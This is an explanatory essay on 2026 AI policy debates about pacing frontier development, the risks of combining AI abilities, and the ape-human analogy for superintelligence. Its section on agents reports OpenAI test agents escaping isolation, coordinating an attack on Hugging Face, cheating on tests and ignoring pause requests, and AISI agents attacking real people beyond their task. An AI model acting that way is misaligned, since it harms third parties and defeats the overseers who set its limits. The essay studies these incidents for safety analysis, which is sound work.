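- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wanted government help with this, but also wanted companies to start voluntarily because passing laws "can take time", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him.
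- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also asked for an exemption from competition law, which may prohibit rival companies from agreeing to slow down together. The exemption would allow them to coordinate but not require it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the technology.

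Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis connected the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they had developed. Amodei had asked for a limit on development rather than release.

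### What today's callers want

Those who want rules now fall roughly into three camps, which differ mainly over what a developer may do in the meantime.

| Position | Prominent supporters | May developers keep building more capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bernie Sanders, ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not up to superintelligence; some would stop well before it |
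| Conditional permission | Many academic AI researchers | Yes, if they can first show that the next model is safe enough |
| Shared pacing | Heads of AI companies | Yes, but more slowly, and with rivals under similar limits |

Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, has gone furthest in the US Congress. His bill of 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Yudkowsky's institute wants an international agreement to halt the work everywhere because it expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it.

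Prohibition also has supporters on the political right. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed it too. Bannon had already campaigned in 2025 against a Republican attempt to stop states from regulating AI. He and Sanders agree about very little else, so the demand is hard to dismiss as one party's project.

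ControlAI, a London campaign group, lobbies lawmakers individually. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement calling on the UK government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The group wants to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement doesn't include that demand, so a parliamentarian who wants only compulsory testing could also sign it.

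Some researchers would permit very capable AI under certain conditions. In *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing that March agreed on a narrower condition, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists.

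The camps partly overlap. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once certain conditions were met, so in principle it is a very strict form of conditional permission. Amodei's June proposal, under which a government could block a model that failed its tests, is also conditional permission. The main disagreement is over what should happen if nobody can demonstrate safety. Prohibitionists and many researchers would then have developers stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

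### Do company leaders mean it?

A company that proposes a rule for everyone can legally follow it already, and faces no legal penalty if it doesn't. Critics therefore suspect that the appeals are marketing or a way to hold back competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of spreading fears that conveniently crush his competitors.

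A company may sincerely support a rule and still not follow it alone. If it slows down by itself, it bears the whole disadvantage, and the world gains little if its rivals carry on. The employees gave this reason for wanting coordination. It is fairer to judge a company's sincerity by what it does when it doesn't need its rivals to act too, and by how it responds to a bill that would bind it.

Anthropic has done the most, though less than it asks of others. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure from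 investors, which is plausible because the company had listed its shares that month. The wait is still a real sacrifice, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop them next year. It could also give the evaluators full access whatever its rivals did, but Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both failed to deliver the employee-like access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

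OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Altman put off a stock market listing that he called "ill-advised" amid the safety concerns, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But his support for binding rules has been inconsistent. In May 2023 he told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

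On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, but did not ask for a law to impose them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI named no one to check compliance and no penalty for a lab that broke the limits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

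Google DeepMind's position is harder to judge. Hassabis wants a body that does not yet exist to test models before release, and Google has not slowed its releases in the meantime. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases fit badly with Hassabis's endorsement of a slower pace, though they don't contradict his call for testing.

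A 2024 California bill known as SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on all these companies. Musk, who kept founding AI companies while warning about AI, supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. The two labs best known for talking about safety were less willing to accept it. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic did too at first. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", as the AI Now Institute recounts.

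Anthropic's demands have grown since then, and some would be inconvenient for the company. Amodei now wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they followed the rules, and would exempt smaller developers. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would more likely ask for the opposite on all three. Willison also notes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which are free to download and compete with Anthropic's own.

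The accusation of insincerity is therefore strongest against leaders who praise a slower pace in general terms but resist, or don't ask for, a law that would bind them. It is weaker against Amodei, who asks for such a law and already follows part of it. The possibility that his company would profit from the rules he wants is a reason to have someone else write them, but it isn't evidence that he doesn't believe in them.

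## Why might perception, communication and large datasets be dangerous together?

A common reason for wanting binding rules is that developers are putting abilities into one machine that used to exist only in separate ones. The argument has four steps:

- A machine that perceives its surroundings can act in settings its developers never prepared it for.
- A machine that converses can get people to help it.
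- A machine trained on vast records knows more than any person.
- A machine that combines these abilities can do things that none of them would allow alone.

The worry is that a single system could notice a locked door, look up the lock and write to a guard to get it opened. A security camera can film the door but can't talk the guard into opening it, and a search engine draws on more text than anybody could read but does nothing until someone types a query.

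Researchers can test each ability fairly directly, but it is harder to test whether combining them adds anything. A machine could be excellent at each of them without becoming dangerous.

### How one model handles pictures, words and actions

A multimodal model can process text, images and sound together because it turns them all into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. Software splits text into short pieces called tokens and looks up a vector for each one. It cuts an image into small squares, and part of the network converts the pixels of each square into a vector. In one well-known design, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The software cuts sound recordings into slices that last a fraction of a second.

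The vectors then pass through the same layers of the network. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the vectors are to one another and updates each one with a weighted mix of the rest. If someone uploads a photo of a kettle and asks "Is it hot?", the vector for "it" can take in information from the squares that show the kettle. The network learns to do this because its training data include pictures with captions and video with speech, and using the pictures helps it predict the words.

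Finally, the model produces probabilities for the next token, software picks one, and the process repeats. The tokens usually spell words, but they can also spell a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, for example by running a program or clicking on part of a screen. In a robot, tokens can represent movements, such as how far to move an arm left. The result comes back to the model as new text, a screenshot or a camera image, and the model continues from there.

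A chatbot and an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task) can therefore be the same network with different software around it, which makes their abilities hard to separate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers who only want a model to program better may also make it better at hacking.

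### Acting in unfamiliar settings

Google DeepMind's RT-2, a robot model from 2023, was an early test of combining vision, language and action. Its developers took a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on both web data and recordings of robot arms at work. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot recordings. In one demonstration, a person asked for something to use as a hammer, and the robot picked out a rock.

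The web data didn't teach RT-2 any new movements, however, so it could only apply those in its robot recordings to new objects. In 2025, a similar model from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. These robots are good evidence that the abilities add to one another, but tasks like putting dishes in a sink are far from dangerous.

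Machines have done much more impressive things in unfamiliar software environments, where they don't need motor skills. There, perceiving largely means reading other computers' responses. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that human experts would need about 20 hours for it. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

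In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. By December it had a partial answer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

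AISI gave the models an objective and no instructions on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

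The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and there were no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. A set-up error also placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nevertheless suspects the models can do more than it observed, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

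Agents remain much less reliable on some other computer tasks. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Astra solved none in the "Elite" class. Although a 39% success rate would be useless in accounting, an attacker with that rate is a serious problem because they can often try again. Each failed attempt does give the defenders another chance to notice.

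A machine can therefore act effectively in unfamiliar computer networks, but the evidence that it can do so in unfamiliar physical settings is much weaker.

### Enlisting people

An AI system that runs entirely on a computer could still get physical work done, spend money or log in to a protected system if it persuaded a person to help, so it matters how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

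The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

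Quantity seems to explain the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

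The systems persuaded people largely by giving them an enormous amount of information, or what looked like information, which they could do because of what they had learned in training. This supports the idea that communication and large datasets reinforce each other.

The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

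When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the policy experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small favour.

AI can therefore out-argue skilled people in a written conversation, but nobody has established that it could recruit someone for an act that is criminal or requires sacrifice. Most people would presumably refuse. But a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once needs only a few people to agree, and it might need their help for only an hour.

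### Knowing more than any person

No person could discuss as wide a range of subjects as a current chatbot, which can cover law, virology and Hungarian grammar. In a 60 Minutes interview, reproduced in part by Digital Scholarship, Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbots know far more than a person does, which suggested to him that they have a "much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

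Hinton's explanation for much of this advantage is that digital copies can share what they learn. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes thousands of identical copies of a model, each studying a different dataset. Each copy works out how it should change its weights to absorb its own data. The copies then average these changes, and all of them adopt the result. If there are *N* copies with weights *w*, and copy *i* works out a change Δ*ᵢ*, the new weights of every copy are

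*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Each copy then benefits from data that only other copies have processed. Humans can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher's connection strengths would be meaningless in a pupil's brain. The pupil has to learn by listening and imitating, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Some arithmetic shows how slow it is. Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who compared 17 languages in 2019, found that people convey about 39 bits of information a second in speech, whatever language they speak. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one as a 16-bit number:

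- The weights take up 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.
- At 39 bits a second, sending them takes about 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds.
- A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the transfer takes about 13,000 years.

Hinton gives a lower figure in an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, where he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". A person speaking without a break would need about 800 years to convey that much.

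Neither figure measures how much a copy has learned, because a trillion random weights take up as many bits as a trillion trained ones and contain no knowledge. Engineers often round 16-bit weights down to 4 bits with little loss of ability, so most of those bits can't have mattered much. A copy that reads one novel can't learn more from it than the novel contains, yet its update may still cover a trillion weights.

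The figure for speech can also be misleading. Saying "the bridge is out" takes about a second, but the warning could change somebody's plans for the whole day because listeners combine it with what they already know.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. On that estimate, a trillion weights could hold two trillion bits, which would take a speaker about 1,600 years to say aloud. That is an eighth of the first estimate, but still an enormous advantage over a human teacher.

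Hinton's method works only between copies with the same structure, so one company's model can't average its weights with another's. Developers use it mainly during training and generally keep the weights fixed after release, so if a released copy discovers something while helping a customer, the other copies don't automatically learn it.

### Knowledge in the laboratory

A person with a knowledgeable assistant can still fail at a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could also misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the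 internet. The models ran without safety filters.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the central series of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages more often than the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

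The trial is also a rough test of the combination argument, because participants had models that could converse, draw on extensive biology knowledge and analyse pictures. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required specific materials. Laboratory work depends on manual skills and small judgements that people rarely write down, so a model can't easily learn them from text.

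The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, or about people who already have laboratory training. Hong and colleagues recommend further physical trials as the models and their users improve.

### Agents that joined forces

Copies of a model can also combine their work, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in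 the attack.

The agents were trying to get passing scores, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some specialised in particular problems, while others coordinated the work. Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that pooling work made the agents far more capable than any one of them, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

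This is the clearest real case of machines doing together what none could do alone. But the agents combined their efforts as a group, which is different from combining sight, speech and knowledge in one machine, and sight played no reported part in the attack. The case also shows that dangerous sharing doesn't require Hinton's averaging, because the agents sent each other their findings in ordinary messages.

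The agents coordinated poorly. They disrupted one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. They also misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Most already had an answer that its grader would have accepted, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, their records were missing some activity, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to help analyse the rest. Their broad account is consistent with OpenAI's own, but the counts are estimates.

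In August, AISI reported another such incident, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened security.

### Is ability dangerous without goals or access?

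A sceptic can accept all of these results and reply that a capable machine does no harm unless it has a reason and the means to do so. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports.

The part of the objection about goals is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary assignment was enough to lead to the agents' actions. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes those actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the grading. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report by Fortune, they found that an agent received the same failing grade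 whether it admitted defeat or the grader caught it cheating, so cheating carried no extra penalty.

A model does nothing without a task, but companies sell agents so that customers can give them tasks. The sceptic has a stronger case about the worst outcomes. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test has a narrow aim, and the July attack isn't evidence that any model has a lasting aim of gaining power over people.

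Better training might make agents keep to their instructions, but the evidence on the newest models is mixed. Astra kept to its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, but AISI found in September that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two organisations used different tests, so both results can be correct, and a good score on one test does little to guarantee that an agent will keep to its instructions elsewhere.

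Access matters more, because a model that can't reach the internet, a bank account or a laboratory has few ways to cause harm. But restricting access is difficult. The agents in OpenAI's July tests obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI was running those tests with reduced safeguards, and it concluded in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

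A company also can't control access to a model that anyone can download. AISI estimates that such models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on downloadable models. If AISI's estimate is right, restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders months to prepare.

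The argument that perception, communication and large datasets are dangerous together is strong when the whole job takes place on computers, because an agent can observe, use what it knows, act and get help from other agents without waiting for a person. In laboratories and factories, an agent still needs human hands or a capable robot, so the case for danger depends on further progress in robotics, or on AI giving people more practical help than the beginners got in 2025.

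## What does the gap between apes and humans tell us about smarter machines?

People could work out afterwards what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, and roughly why. Many who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could do the same with a machine much smarter than its investigators, and they often explain the doubt by comparing humans with apes. As an argument, the comparison has three steps:

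1. A modest difference between human and ape brains gave humans abilities such as spaceflight, which apes can't even conceive of.
2. A machine could exceed humans by as much as humans exceed apes, or by more.
3. Humans could therefore neither foresee nor control what such a machine would do.

If a modest change to the brain made an enormous difference to what a species can do, engineers might not have to improve much on human intelligence before the results became as strange to us as human achievements are to apes.

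### From horses to gorillas

The idea is older than computers. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that people would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

A well-known modern version of this argument is *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky imagines someone looking at life on Earth five million years ago, when predators had claws and their prey had shells, horns and venom. The ancestors of humans, whom he calls the "Squishy Things", had none of these. The observer would have laughed at the suggestion that their soft fingers would one day cut steel or edit DNA, yet their descendants did both and walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought an AI could do little without a robot body or a bank account, though the first humans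 had no machines or money either.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. In his TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he made the same point about chimpanzees, which are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. He also compared the physicist Ed Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, and said their brains are "basically the same thing", except that one is larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring.

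Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his description of the gorillas' position: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Campanella (2024) opens an opinion piece, reprinted in the Taipei Times, with the gorilla problem and argues that people need "appropriate rules" and global coordination to avoid the gorillas' fate.

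### Understanding and control

The conclusion claims both that people couldn't understand a much smarter machine and that they couldn't control it, but either could be true without the other. For example, a casual chess player doesn't understand why a chess program makes its moves but can close the laptop, while a prisoner may understand exactly what the guards are doing and still be unable to leave.

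The spaceflight example is mainly about understanding, but Bostrom and Russell were mainly concerned with control. Understanding the timber trade would not help gorillas much if they still had no control over it.

Control can also fail to different degrees. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes losing local control, when the people legally responsible for an AI system can no longer control it, from losing general control, when nobody can. The July attack was at worst a temporary loss of local control. The ape comparison is about losing general control, which has never happened.

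### How different are the brains?

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts that split at about 7 million years ago and the split from gorillas at about 9 million, which is close to Russell's figure of ten million. Bostrom counts 250,000 generations since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and he thinks that is too few for evolution to have produced many complicated new mechanisms.

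Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes and contain about three times as many neurons, the cells that carry signals. The whole-brain counts below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The counts for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, come from *The uniqueness of the human brain* for humans and *The elephant brain in numbers* for the other species.

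| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

These numbers are less exact than they look. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the human total between 61 and 99 billion neurons, or 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee figure. Three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, so humans may have anywhere from slightly more cortical neurons than chimpanzees to well over twice as many.

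The human brain seems to be an enlarged primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its proportions are what one would expect for a primate with that many neurons. The enlargement may have required little genetic change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in how genes are switched on may have contributed to it by prolonging growth before birth.

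So "modest" fairly describes the anatomy, but it's less clear that brain size explains the difference in ability. An elephant has nearly three times as many neurons as a person, though most of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Gorillas have more neurons than chimpanzees, and nobody has shown that gorillas are smarter.

A human's cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's would cover one, according to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. But the article attributes human intelligence mainly to the refinement of a specialised ability, such as language. If that is right, the ape comparison gives less reason to expect a leap in intelligence from making AI models larger, because they already have language.

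### Toddlers against apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, an age when reading and school have had little influence. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

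Ten of the tasks were about the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup, moved the cups around, and let the participant choose a cup. Others involved comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The six social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it, following a person's gaze, and guessing what someone was trying and failing to do.

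The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick. In the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. These results count against the idea that humans have more of a single all-purpose ability, which should have given the children a similar lead in both sets of tasks.

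Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans' special advantage is an early talent for learning from other people, which gives a child access to what its group has worked out. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On their account, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it doesn't measure the gap between adults. The children had also been talking for about a year, and a human ran every test. Both may have helped them in the social tasks.

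*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) gives another reason for caution. The researchers gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes, although their cortices contain only 1 to 3 billion neurons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial understanding and tool use, but at none of the social tasks. Either the number of neurons matters less than people assume, or the tests miss much of what apes can do. Schmitt and colleagues think the tests may well underestimate both the animals and the differences between species, because the designers set out to detect human skills. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on tests of the same sort.

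The second step of the argument seems to require ranking species on one scale, which is hard to do. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that humans and other large-brained primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. AI systems are even harder to rank, because the same model can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between such systems, which she calls "savant" AIs, and superintelligence. A savant could still be dangerous if it excelled at hacking or persuasion, for example.

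### Did brains or culture put people in space?

The most serious problem for the ape comparison is that spaceflight came so late. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people had brains about as large as ours, though less round. Yuri Gagarin flew in space in 1961. For more than 99.9% of the time in between, no human could have conceived of an orbital rocket any better than a chimpanzee can.

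Brains changed little over that period, but people's knowledge grew enormously. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mostly to this accumulated culture, not to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it so that it nourished them. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

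Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, compares this accumulation to a ratchet. Each generation keeps most of what earlier ones discovered and adds a little, so knowledge is seldom lost.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) uses this history to argue against the whole analogy. He says that humans differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, so he describes both as steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once. A machine might predict the planets' motion slightly better than astronomers do, but it can't repeat the leap from no physics to some. He adds that the leap happened between early and modern humans, through culture, and that a human brain on its own doesn't accomplish much.

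Bostrom argues that technology is only the immediate cause of human power, and the brain is the ultimate one. The case of the bonobo Kanzi supports this view, since he spent his life among researchers who did their best to teach him and still didn't learn physics. Culture can accumulate only in brains that are able to absorb it. There's also evidence that culture and brains evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better.

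Probably a modest change in the brain let culture start to accumulate, and culture then very slowly produced the rest of the gap between apes and humans. This doesn't settle whether there is another threshold above the human one. Vinding thinks there isn't, but he relies heavily on examples such as planetary motion, where human theories already work extremely well. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how brains produce thought, so there may be more large steps left than he allows.

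The other reply is that a machine doesn't have to wait 300,000 years for its culture, because it learns from what people have already written, and developers can run many copies that share what they learn. Henrich holds that larger and better-connected populations produce more inventions. If so, a vast population of AI agents in constant contact could invent things faster than people do, even if no single agent were a genius. Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a company can do more than a person but is still constrained by human abilities, a limit that wouldn't apply to a company staffed by machines.

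The objection from culture therefore makes it less plausible that a single brilliant machine will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else, but it makes a large, fast and well-coordinated population of fairly capable machines more worrying.

Humans would still start from a much better position than apes did, because they already have the culture that the machines learn from and can put the machines to work for themselves. New knowledge also tends to require experiments, and however quickly machines exchange ideas, they have to wait for a crop to ripen or a patient to recover.

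### Could people understand a smarter machine?

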